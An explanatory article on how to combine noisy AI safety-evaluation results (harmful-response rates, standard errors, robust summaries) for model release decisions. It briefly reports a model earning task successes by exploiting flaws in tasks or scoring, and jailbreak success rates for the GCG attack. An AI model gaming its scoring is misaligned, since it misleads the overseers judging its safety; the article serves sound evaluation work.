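# Combining noisy safety-evaluation results for AI release decisions

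## What is being combined, and what decision does it serve?

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model responds to harmful requests, or how much it could help with something dangerous. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run many such tests before they release a new model. The results rarely agree, because the same model scores a little differently from one day to the next, some graders are stricter than others, and two tests of the same danger can point in different directions. Someone still has to use these results to make one decision, which in the words of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers "whether, how, and under what conditions" a system is released. At its simplest, the choice is to release the model, hold it back, or test further. Two common formulas for combining the results can lead to opposite decisions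 from the same data.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the release decision. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable, with a safety margin for the weaknesses of their own tests. Otherwise they must restrict the model or keep it off the market, add protections, and assess it again. Each company chooses how to decide from test scores whether the risks are acceptable, and must describe and justify its method.

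### From one response to one number

The smallest unit is the item, which is one test case. An item can be a single prompt, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, or a whole task for an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools). A judge scores the model's response as safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person but is often another AI model, because people are too slow to score tens of thousands of responses. The harmful-response rate is the share of responses scored as unsafe, so 12 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts give a rate of 1.2 percent.

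A good deal of information has already been lost by then. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that the same fail mark can mean that the model lacked the skill, the model refused, a tool was broken or the policy was ambiguous. Reynolds also argues for treating disagreement between labels as a clue about the test.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so testers often give a model the same prompt several times. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), merges these repeated responses into one score per test item before it computes anything across items. It uses the mean by default, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, but a tester can also choose the median (the middle value), the most common value or the maximum. Suppose a model answers a prompt five times and one answer is harmful. If a harmful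 answer counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, the item scores 0.2 by the mean, 0 by the median and 1 by the maximum.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a published result where it matters whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the document describing the model and its tests, lists four harmful cases among 328 test prompts, or about 1.2 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. A release decision should use the per-response rate because users receive responses, but outsiders can't calculate that rate from the card.

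Next, evaluators combine the item scores into one result for the whole test, usually a mean. That result describes the items in the test, but it may not describe the requests that real users will send. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", which ExecutiveGov summarizes as an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions.

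Testers who distrust a single judge use several. Inspect can take their most frequent verdict, require a majority, or keep every verdict separately, as described in UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers*. Results from different tests also need combining. *HELM Safety*, a late-2024 Stanford comparison of 24 models by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, averaged the scores of two AI judges wherever a test needed one, then averaged the results of five tests. The tests ranged in size from 100 prompts to 58,492 questions. One measured social bias, and another included harmless requests that a model ought to answer. Averaging over tests gives each of them the same weight, which is a judgment about what matters even if nobody made it deliberately.

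Results can also be combined across runs and checkpoints. A run is one complete pass of a model through a set of items, and repeating it shows how much the result varies. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from some point in its training. The EU chapter asks for lighter tests at trigger points along the way, which a company can define by time or training compute, among other things. Averaging over runs combines repeated measurements of one model, but averaging over checkpoints mixes results from different models, only one of which will be released. A bad result at an early checkpoint may reflect a flaw that later training removed, or one that is still there and that later tests missed.

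Inspect displays the first metric of the first score as the headline number unless the tester picks another, so the order of the scores and metrics can determine which figure people see.

### How often, and how capable

Some of these numbers measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally calls the first capabilities and the second propensities. The harmful-response rate measures a propensity. Capability tests measure whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network when a skilled person is trying hard to make it succeed. A single test score can depend on both capabilities and propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which will probably do poorly at persuasion tasks. Its low score would be weak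 evidence that it lacked the skill.

An extreme result matters differently when estimating a rate than when testing for a capability. One harmful response among 10,000 changes the harmful-response rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But a model that breaks into a simulated company network once in ten attempts has shown that it can break in, despite the nine failures. Its 10% success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly notes that a low success rate can still matter in practice if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

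Kaur describes the same asymmetry using the odds that a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. A reproduced example multiplies those odds by one over the test's false-positive rate. If the test would yield a spurious finding one time in 20 on a model that lacks the ability, the odds are multiplied by 20. A clean result hardly changes the odds when the output is rare, however many prompts the tester uses.

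Low capability scores are also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because scores depend on the effort put into the test. OpenAI cites a cyber test by AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Scores were still rising at the largest budget, so the result is a lower bound. The highest credible score is often closest to the model's true capability, and averaging it with scores from weaker attempts makes the estimate too low.

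Checking whether the maximum is credible requires reading what the model did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. With those successes disallowed, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

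### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A release decision needs a limit, the value of a safety measure beyond which a developer should not release the model as it stands. Tests only estimate which side of the limit a model is on, so the developer may release a model whose true risk is beyond the limit (a false clearance) or hold back one whose true risk is within it (a false alarm).

A false clearance is usually worse than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes time and money, mostly the developer's, and further testing will usually expose the mistake. A false clearance can hurt people who had no part in the decision, and people tend to discover it only after the harm has begun. A company can then withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for download. But false alarms also keep a better model from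 users, and a team whose alarms keep proving false will learn to ignore them.

Kaur turns the imbalance into a rule. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. Release is the better choice only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. With L at 100, the developer should release only if it puts the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 percent or less. Nobody can state L precisely for a serious danger, but it is hard to think of one for which the two mistakes would be equally bad.

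Test results can also go wrong in two ways. Variance is the amount by which repeated measurements differ from each other, and averaging more runs helps with it. Bias is error that leans in one direction, and more runs of the same kind don't reduce it. Kaiyom and colleagues ran into a likely source of bias when they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge. On the hardest combination of model and test, it gave a usable grade for only 72.8 percent of the responses, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect leaves a response out of the calculation when the judge returns no readable verdict. If a judge refuses in this way under Inspect, the worst responses are the most likely to be left out, which makes the model look safer than it is, however many runs are averaged.

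An outlier is a result far from the others, whatever its cause. Readers can easily forget that an outlier need not be a mistake, because the word suggests one in everyday use.

### Ten runs, three summaries

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer runs the same 1,000 prompts through a model ten times. The developer's limit is a harmful-response rate of 1.5 percent. The rates from the ten runs, in ascending order, are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.4 percent.

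| Summary | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of all ten, divided by ten | 1.6% | Hold |
| Median | Midpoint of the fifth and sixth values | 1.1% | Release |
| 10 percent trimmed mean | Mean of the eight values left after dropping the lowest and the highest | 1.1% | Release |

The whole disagreement comes from the tenth run. The judge scored 64 responses as unsafe in that run, which is 40 percent of all the unsafe responses in the exercise. It scored only 8 to 13 as unsafe in each of the other nine runs, which average just under 1.1 percent. At that rate, chance typically moves the count by about three, so something other than luck made the tenth run different.

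Perhaps the judge broke. Suppose the judge is an AI model that its supplier updated overnight, and the new version marks a refusal as unsafe whenever the refusal repeats the wording of the request. The judge then marked about fifty polite refusals as harmful, although the tested model's behavior had not changed. In that case, 1.1 percent is about right, and holding back the tested model because of the mean would be a false alarm.

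Scoring errors of this sort are common enough. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested small models to see whether their answers changed when the server processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time. A hand check of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones. The rest were scoring artefacts, such as a refusal in different words. (A single reviewer did the checking.)

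Or perhaps the judge worked correctly and the fault is real. A trained model reaches its users through a serving configuration, meaning the software that runs it, the numerical precision of its calculations, and the way the server groups requests. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that these settings can change how a model behaves even when the model itself stays the same. Nine runs might have used one configuration and the tenth another, which the company uses for some customers and under which the model really does give harmful answers to 64 prompts in 1,000.

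A jump of that size is plausible. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on different inference engines, the programs that execute a trained model. One model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training) varied by 8.9 percentage points with the choice of engine alone, more than the 5.3 points that separate the invented tenth run from the average of the rest. It was a small open model, and the effect may well be weaker elsewhere. Kadadekar's study found mostly scoring errors, along with 17 real changes in behaviour, a rate of only about 0.16 percent.

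If the fault is real, the damage depends on what share of requests pass through the bad configuration. If that share is a tenth and users send prompts like those in the test, the overall harmful-response rate is 1.6 percent. The mean matches this rate only because one run in ten happened to use that configuration. The overall rate reaches the limit when the share is about 8 percent, and it is 3.7 percent when the share is half. If only one request in a hundred uses the bad configuration, the overall rate stays at 1.1 percent, but the customers who send those requests still face a rate of 6.4 percent.

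The ten percentages are the same in both stories, and they don't include the state of the judge or the share of traffic. A summary can be right or wrong only about a particular target quantity, which statisticians call an "estimand", and the developer hasn't yet said which one it wants. It could be the rate in a typical run, the rate across all users, or the rate in the worst configuration that any user will meet. It is also unclear whether the tenth run measured that quantity badly or was the only run that caught the problem.

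## How much do safety scores vary, and why?

Nine of the ten runs in the invented example gave harmful-response rates between 0.8 and 1.3 percent, although the model and prompts were the same every time. Safety scores vary like this even when nothing has gone wrong. To judge whether the tenth run is unusual, a developer first needs to know how much scores normally vary and why.

### Where the variation comes from

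Safety scores vary partly because of randomness in the model's responses, which a setting called the temperature controls. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable tokens. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so changing it usually changes the response.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often changing the temperature or random seed changes whether a model refuses a harmful prompt. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings (four temperatures, five seeds), and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings. When the temperature was held at 1 and only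 the seed changed, 13 to 24 percent did. Even at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12 percent did. Larsen attributes this to small differences in graphics chips' calculations and to an inconsistent judge.

Flips on separate prompts partly cancel in a total, so they affect an overall rate less than the numbers above might suggest. If 250 of 1,000 prompts each had an even chance of producing a harmful response, the harmful-response rate would still move by only about 0.8 points from run to run. That is acceptable for a tester who wants an overall rate, but one response is not enough to judge whether a particular prompt is safe. At temperature 1, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Larsen studied most closely, agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling only about 90 percent of the time. Instability also varied by type of request. In the same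 model, 89 percent of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. The choice of judge mattered too. When a different judge labeled the same responses, the share of prompts that flipped rose from 27 to 32 percent.

The prompts are also a sample, and often a small one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that public sets of harmful prompts typically contain 100 to 500, and some researchers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is larger, because responses vary and real requests don't follow the same simple pattern as the test prompts. They argue that many such sources of noise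 together can make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly.

The choice of items matters most when the models are close in performance, as two late checkpoints usually are. Xu, Li and Salas (2026) repeatedly drew 500 to 800 items from about 2,400 questions about images (*Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*). The order of two checkpoints reversed in 32.5 percent of comparisons when many of the images contained unreadable text, and in 11.2 percent after the team removed those images. The study tested quality, not safety, but safety prompts can be just as ambiguous.

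Even on large tests, small gaps between models can be due to chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared neighboring models in a ranking of nine, using their published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a question-by-question comparison might have distinguished more of the models.

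Wording can matter more than any of this. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, which automatically searches for strings of characters that make a model comply. The attack succeeded on 77 percent of requests with the model's usual system message (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and on 47 percent without it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a similar finding for capability tests. In *BrittleBench* (Romanou and colleagues, 2026), changes to the input that kept its meaning accounted for up to half of the variance in performance.

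The same attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent depending on the test infrastructure, even with the system message in place. The setups differed in the template that formats a conversation, the rules for filtering out unusable characters and the numerical precision of the model. Lowering the precision alone reduced the rate from 77 to 71 percent. A competent researcher could have chosen any of these setups, and many papers don't report which they used. The 14-point range is wider than the 8.9 points that Pape and colleagues found between inference engines.

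Scores on agent tests also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models at the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six harnesses. Some models did better with one harness and some with another, and this effect had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3.5 points. The public leaderboard's error bars reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs. Terminal-Bench measures capability, so the 3.5-point figure may not carry over to safety tests of agents, though those tests also need a harness.

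Judges add errors of their own, and two recent studies seem to disagree about how much. Messing had three AI judges score 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that 44 percent of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Kaplan (2026) found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that most of the noise came from the tested model and little from the judge. The study designs explain much of the difference. Messing scored the same responses repeatedly, so variation in the tested models' output could not contribute. Kaplan drew fresh responses and compared each model with itself under one judge, so any constant bias in the judge canceled out.

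### The standard error of a rate

A standard error says how far an estimate typically lands from the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate it for tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, starts by treating the items in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool of possible items. The average over the pool is what the tester wants to know. If each response is simply safe or unsafe, p is the measured rate and n is the number of items, then:

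standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

About 95 percent of the time, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. (This is only rough when the count of unsafe responses is very low.)

In the ten-run example, a rate of 1.1 percent on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.33 points. The tenth run, at 6.4 percent, is 5.3 points higher, or about 16 standard errors. The chance of seeing 64 or more unsafe responses where 11 are expected is less than one in a billion billion. Even if the true standard error were three times as large, the tenth run would still be more than five standard errors higher. Sampling chance can't explain the gap, so it has a cause that somebody can find, though this calculation doesn't identify it.

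If anything, the formula overestimates chance variation here, because it assumes that each run draws new prompts, whereas all ten runs used the same 1,000. The nine ordinary runs have a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, about half of what the formula gives.

### When the items come in groups

The formula assumes that items are drawn independently, but often they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get many of them wrong. Miller's correction accounts for how strongly scores within each group of related questions are correlated and increases the standard error accordingly. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points instead of 0.44, about three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10 percent.

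Safety tests are prone to this because their writers often lengthen a list of harmful requests by rewording each one or wrapping it in several different jailbreaks. Beyer and colleagues complain that AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets, consists mainly of prompts with highly repetitive structure. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and paraphrased each one six ways, making 180 prompts, but counted only the 30 questions as independent.

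The correction is simple when all groups are the same size. With m items in each group and a correlation of r between scores in the same group, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the example are 100 requests in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of 2.8 and the standard error of one run rises from 0.33 to 0.55 points, which makes the test about as precise as one with 360 unrelated prompts.

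### What more runs can and cannot fix

Testers who worry about noise usually run the test again. Miller's analysis shows how much this helps. If every prompt gets K responses and the tester averages them prompt by prompt, then:

variance of the overall rate = ( variance between prompts + variance between responses ÷ K ) ÷ n

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. The variance between prompts remains because some requests are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer, and the test contains only one of many possible sets of 1,000 prompts. Repeating these prompts a million times would measure the model's behavior on them almost perfectly but add no information about other prompts. In an example of Miller's where item difficulty is spread evenly, two responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third compared with one response, four cut it by half, and the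 reduction can never exceed two-thirds.

The nine ordinary runs give a rough split of the invented model's variance between prompts and responses. The single-run standard error of 0.33 points includes both kinds of variance, while the 0.16 points of variation between runs includes only the variance between responses. Squaring both figures shows that responses account for just under a quarter of the total variance and prompts for the rest, though nine runs give only an imprecise estimate of the 0.16. The table shows the results of different calculations for a rate of 1.1 percent.

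| Calculation | Standard error | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 1,000 prompts | 0.33 points | 0.5 to 1.7% |
| Nine runs, counted as 9,000 separate prompts | 0.11 points | 0.9 to 1.3% |
| Nine runs, averaged prompt by prompt | 0.29 points | 0.5 to 1.7% |
| The same, if the prompts are 100 requests in ten wordings | 0.53 points | 0.1 to 2.1% |

The second row shows an easy mistake to make, and a dangerous one, because it puts the whole range safely below the developer's limit of 1.5 percent. The correct calculation in the third row gives nearly the same range as a single run, for nine times the money, and extends past the limit. So even without the tenth run, this test can't establish that the model is within the limit on the wider pool of harmful requests.

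Which row matters depends on what the developer wants to estimate. A release decision concerns how the model will handle future requests, so the choice of prompts adds error. If the developer only wants to know how the model behaves on exactly these 1,000 prompts, that choice adds no error, and the nine runs give an answer accurate to about 0.05 points. Comparing runs on the same prompts is also the right way to find a broken run.

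Messing notes that OpenAI calculates the error bars in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI acknowledges in the cards that this can make the error bars too narrow. Messing advises readers to treat any error bar based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

Lowering the temperature makes the runs agree, but it can also bias the score. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model that averages 67 percent at temperature 1 scores 75 percent at temperature zero. In a safety test, this bias can easily hide danger. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in ten at the normal temperature, a test at temperature zero will probably miss it, and users will keep getting that answer.

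### How much the usual error bars leave out

Miller's corrections deal with items and responses. Messing's calculation also includes the wording of instructions, the choice of judge and the temperature. In the May 2026 version of Messing's paper, the usual standard errors were 40 to 60 percent smaller than those that included all these sources of variation. In a later version, they were 53 to 70 percent smaller for the tests of safety and political ideology. A standard error that is 60 percent too small needs to be multiplied by 2.5, which would raise the 0.33 points in the example to about 0.8.

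The missing part of the uncertainty doesn't shrink as the test grows. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Error bars based on one AI judge and one set of instructions should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. They did with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained it less than 80 percent of the time, because the extra data narrowed the error bars around one judge's ratings.

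These percentages depend on the task, and Messing recommends measuring them again with a small pilot study. The safety data do give an idea of where money is well spent. Scoring each response with three judges and three sets of instructions cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of a single score. The full experiment, which also repeated every scoring eight times, cut it by only another 3 percent, at 120 times the cost of a single score. The wording of the judges' instructions mattered little in this experiment, but that is no evidence that rephrasing the harmful requests would make little difference.

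### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is less safe than the old one. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so if both answer the same prompts, much of the error from the choice of prompts cancels in the difference between their scores. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. The more correlated the two models' scores are, the more this reduces the variance of the estimated difference. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 halves that variance if both models' scores vary equally.

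Suppose the old model gives harmful responses to 12 of 1,000 prompts and the new one to 22, with 10 prompts on both lists. A tester who treats these as two separate samples gets a difference of 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 0.58. That is 1.7 standard errors, which chance produces fairly often. Comparing the models prompt by prompt shows 12 prompts where only the new model gave a harmful response and 2 where only the old one did. The standard error falls to 0.37 points, so the difference is 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The tester can also read the 12 prompts where the new model did worse.

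Kaplan adds a check that any developer could copy, which is to compare one model with itself, using two independent sets of responses, before comparing two models. The difference should be zero apart from noise, and the size of that noise shows how small a change the test can detect. Pairing will still miss a change in the model that falls entirely within the judge's blind spot, because that change cancels along with the judge's other errors.

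### Averaging over checkpoints

Neighboring checkpoints get slightly different scores because training adjusts the weights a little at every step. *Signal and Noise*, published in August 2025 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, measured this variation using 900,000 results from 465 models. It defined a test's noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints, such as the final 30 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The signal was the largest score gap between any two models of similar size. Ai2 also retrained models from different random seeds and found that the resulting noise was closely related to the noise between checkpoints, which takes much less compute to measure.

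When Ai2 used small models to predict a larger model's scores, the prediction was off by less than 0.1 percent on HellaSwag, a language test with little noise, and by 15.7 percent on MBPP, a noisy programming test. The ratio of signal to noise also explained 63 percent of the variation between tests in how reliably small models' scores alone could be used to identify the better of two training datasets.

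Averaging scores across checkpoints can reduce noise. If the noise at each checkpoint were independent, the average of five checkpoints would have less than half the noise of one. The technical report accompanying *Signal and Noise* reports consistent improvements from averaging over intermediate checkpoints.

But Ai2 was choosing between datasets and predicting the performance of larger models. For those purposes no single checkpoint matters, and the variation around the trend is a nuisance. A developer about to release a model needs to know about the one checkpoint that users will get. Suppose the last five checkpoints have harmful-response rates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 percent. Their average is 1.4 percent, just inside the limit of 1.5, but the last checkpoint, which is the one up for release, has twice the permitted rate. On 1,000 prompts, 3.0 percent is about six standard errors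 above the other four, so it is very unlikely to be ordinary variation. The earlier checkpoints are still useful for showing how much variation to expect, but their results shouldn't be averaged with the last one's.

Smoothing is most likely to hide a real change when the training has changed, for example when the developer has fine-tuned the model on new data between two checkpoints. Kaplan fine-tuned separate versions of a small reasoning model on medical advice, each with a larger share of subtly harmful answers. Up to a share of three-quarters, the model behaved indistinguishably from a version trained only on correct advice, but at 90 percent its behavior shifted suddenly. Averaging across those versions would have made the one bad result look milder than it was. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the share of harmful answers grew.

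## What do medians, trimmed means and outlier filters protect against?

The developer in the ten-run example would hold the model back if it used the mean, but release it if it used the median or the trimmed mean. Statisticians recommend these two summaries for data in which a few results are wrong, and they call a summary robust if a small share of wrong results can't change it much.

In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) collected figures from engineering, industry and medicine and concluded that 5 to 10 percent of the values in a data set are typically wrong. Most of the causes were mundane, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, but Hampel also lists accidentally measuring a member of a different population. An evaluation run on a second serving configuration fits that description, and if some customers use that configuration, the developer needs to know about the result.

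### Six summaries of the same ten runs

The ten harmful-response rates were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.4 percent. The mean counts all ten equally, the median depends only on the middle two, and 10 percent trimming drops the lowest and highest results, 0.8 and 6.4.

A winsorized mean still averages ten values, but it first replaces the extreme results with their nearest neighbors. With 10 percent winsorizing, the 0.8 becomes 0.9 and the 6.4 becomes 1.3.

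To get a median of means, the tester splits the runs into groups at random, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. The result is the ordinary median if each group has one run, and the ordinary mean if there is only one group.

An outlier filter removes results that lie too far from the others. A common version sets its cutoff using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the results from their own median. The distances of the ten runs from their median of 1.1 percent are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 5.3 points, so the MAD is 0.1 points. For normally distributed data, the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the MAD, so the MAD is multiplied by 1.48 to put it on the same scale. A cutoff of three scaled deviations is 0.44 points, so the filter keeps everything between 0.66 and 1.54 percent and flags only the 6.4 percent result.

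| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all ten | 1.6% |
| Median | Midpoint of the fifth and sixth values | 1.1% |
| 10 percent trimmed mean | Average of the middle eight | 1.1% |
| 10 percent winsorized mean | Average of all ten after changing 0.8 to 0.9 and 6.4 to 1.3 | 1.1% |
| Median of means, five pairs | Median of the five pair averages | 1.0 to 1.2%, depending on the pairs |
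| MAD filter, then mean | Average of the nine runs within 0.44 points of the median | 1.1% |

A filter that flags results more than three ordinary standard deviations from the mean would have missed the 6.4. That result raises the standard deviation of the ten runs to 1.7 points, so the result is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Such a filter can never flag anything in a set of ten, because no result can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

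In this example, the MAD filter's upper cutoff of 1.54 percent is almost the same as the developer's limit of 1.5 percent, so the filter would have removed the tenth run even if it had come in at 1.6 percent, just over the limit. When ordinary runs cluster tightly below the limit, the filter treats any single run bad enough to raise doubts about the release as an outlier and removes it.

### How far a few results can move a summary

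Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, divides the classical theory into two approaches. Peter Huber looked for the summary with the smallest worst-case error, and Frank Hampel studied the influence of a single observation.

Huber's contamination model describes the data as a mixture:

distribution of results = (1 − ε) × normal distribution + ε × unknown distribution

Here ε is a small share, such as 0.1, and the unknown distribution can be anything. The aim is to estimate the center of the normal part, so using the model means assuming that the other part is of no interest. That is reasonable for copying mistakes, but it is the point in dispute for the tenth run.

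The median does very well if the contamination is of the kind Huber assumed. *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings* (Bernstein, 2025) recounts that Huber's textbook defends the median because it has the smallest maximum bias of any summary that shifts by the same amount as the data. Suppose a tenth of the results are wrong and all of them are too high. In a large sample, the median then falls at the 56th percentile of the correct results instead of the 50th. If the correct results are normally distributed, that is an error of 0.14 standard deviations however high the wrong values are, whereas the error in the mean has no upper limit.

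The breakdown point measures how many wrong results a summary can withstand. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and a simpler version for finite samples to David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. *Breakdown and Groups* states that version formally: find the smallest number of results that somebody would have to alter to push the summary arbitrarily far, and divide it by the total number. Among ten runs, one is enough to break the mean. It takes two to break the 10 percent trimmed or winsorized mean, three to break the median of five pairs, and five to break the median or the MAD filter. (A rate can't exceed 100 percent, so one bad run can raise the mean of ten by only about 10 points, but that is plenty when the limit is 1.5.)

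A high breakdown point is a drawback when the extreme results are real. If four of the ten runs had returned 6.4 percent because the model really was that unsafe in some configurations, the mean would be about 3.2 percent, but the median would be no higher than 1.3 percent. The median discounts four extreme runs whether they are broken or accurate, so even accurate ones would not change the decision.

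Hampel's influence measure describes how much an estimate changes when one result changes. If the model had given harmful answers to 64 percent of the prompts in the tenth run instead of 6.4 percent, the mean would have risen from 1.6 to 7.4 percent, while the median would have stayed at 1.1. An extreme result has a small, capped effect on a trimmed mean. Trimming removes the 6.4 and keeps the 1.3, which gives 1.10. If the tenth run had been an ordinary 1.1, trimming would have removed the 1.3 instead and given 1.08.

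None of these methods protects against an error that affects every run. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses each time, all six summaries are about half the correct value, and no run looks unusual.

### What robustness costs on clean data

When nothing is wrong with the data, a robust summary is usually less precise than the mean. For large samples of normal data, the variance of the median is π/2 (about 1.57) times that of the mean, so a tester needs about 157 runs for the median to be as precise as the mean of 100. The loss of precision is somewhat smaller in small samples.

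In the example, the median's lower precision hardly matters. With ten runs as steady as the nine ordinary ones, the standard error would be 0.05 points for the mean and 0.06 for the median. Neither summary reduces the larger uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

The mean loses its advantage quickly as the data get worse. Hampel reports calculations by the statistician John Tukey for data in which up to a tenth of the results came from a distribution three times as wide as the rest. With a tenth contaminated, the mean's efficiency fell to about 70 percent, so it needed about 1.4 times as many results as the best possible method to be equally precise. The median did better than the mean at that level of contamination. A mean trimmed by 6 percent kept an efficiency above about 95 percent over nearly the whole range of contamination. If stray measurement errors are the only worry, light trimming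 protects against them with little loss of efficiency.

Median of means instead estimates the true mean when occasional large values make the ordinary average erratic. Liu and Roberts (2026), in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, compare how many results each method needs to guarantee a given accuracy when a tester knows only that the variance is finite. By their formulas, the median of means needs five times as many results as the mean for a 5 percent chance of missing that accuracy, but less than a quarter as many for a 0.1 percent chance. So the method helps when a tester needs very high confidence and the data have long tails.

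A harmful-response rate is an average of zeros and ones, so no single response can distort it much. The ordinary mean already has a strong guarantee for such data, and median of means adds little if the responses are independent. The developer in the example is instead worried about a fault that affects a whole run at once.

### Why more runs don't settle the disagreement

The example looks like a dispute over noise, which more data should resolve. But Liu and Roberts show why it wouldn't. They study computer simulations that sometimes fail and return a wrong number without any warning. Let a share q of the results equal a usual value u, while the rest equal an extreme value V. As the number of results grows, the two summaries approach:

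mean → q × u + (1 − q) × V

median → u, as long as q is more than one half

The first line is the definition of an average. The second holds because if more than half of the sorted results equal u, the middle one must be u, whatever V is.

In the example, u is about 1.07 percent (the average of the nine ordinary runs), V is 6.4 percent and q is 0.9. As runs accumulate, the mean approaches 0.9 × 1.07 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 1.6 percent. The median approaches the usual value, which is about 1.1 percent once the small variation between ordinary runs is included. The gap between the mean and the usual value is (1 − q) × (V − u), or about half a percentage point, and it doesn't shrink with more runs. After a thousand runs, the developer would have very precise estimates of both the mean and the median but would still have to choose between them.

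The mean therefore estimates the harmful-response rate over everything the runs cover, including bad configurations, while the median estimates the rate in a typical run. Liu and Roberts advise choosing the summary to fit the quantity that matters, and they warn that replacing a mean with a median can change the problem being solved. The choice is easy for their simulations because nobody wants to include the output of a crashed program. Hampel describes the opposite case, such as incomes, where the extreme values are genuine and somebody needs to know the average over all the values. He writes that robust methods don't apply there and that the only remedy is to take great care over the extremes and otherwise "hope and pray".

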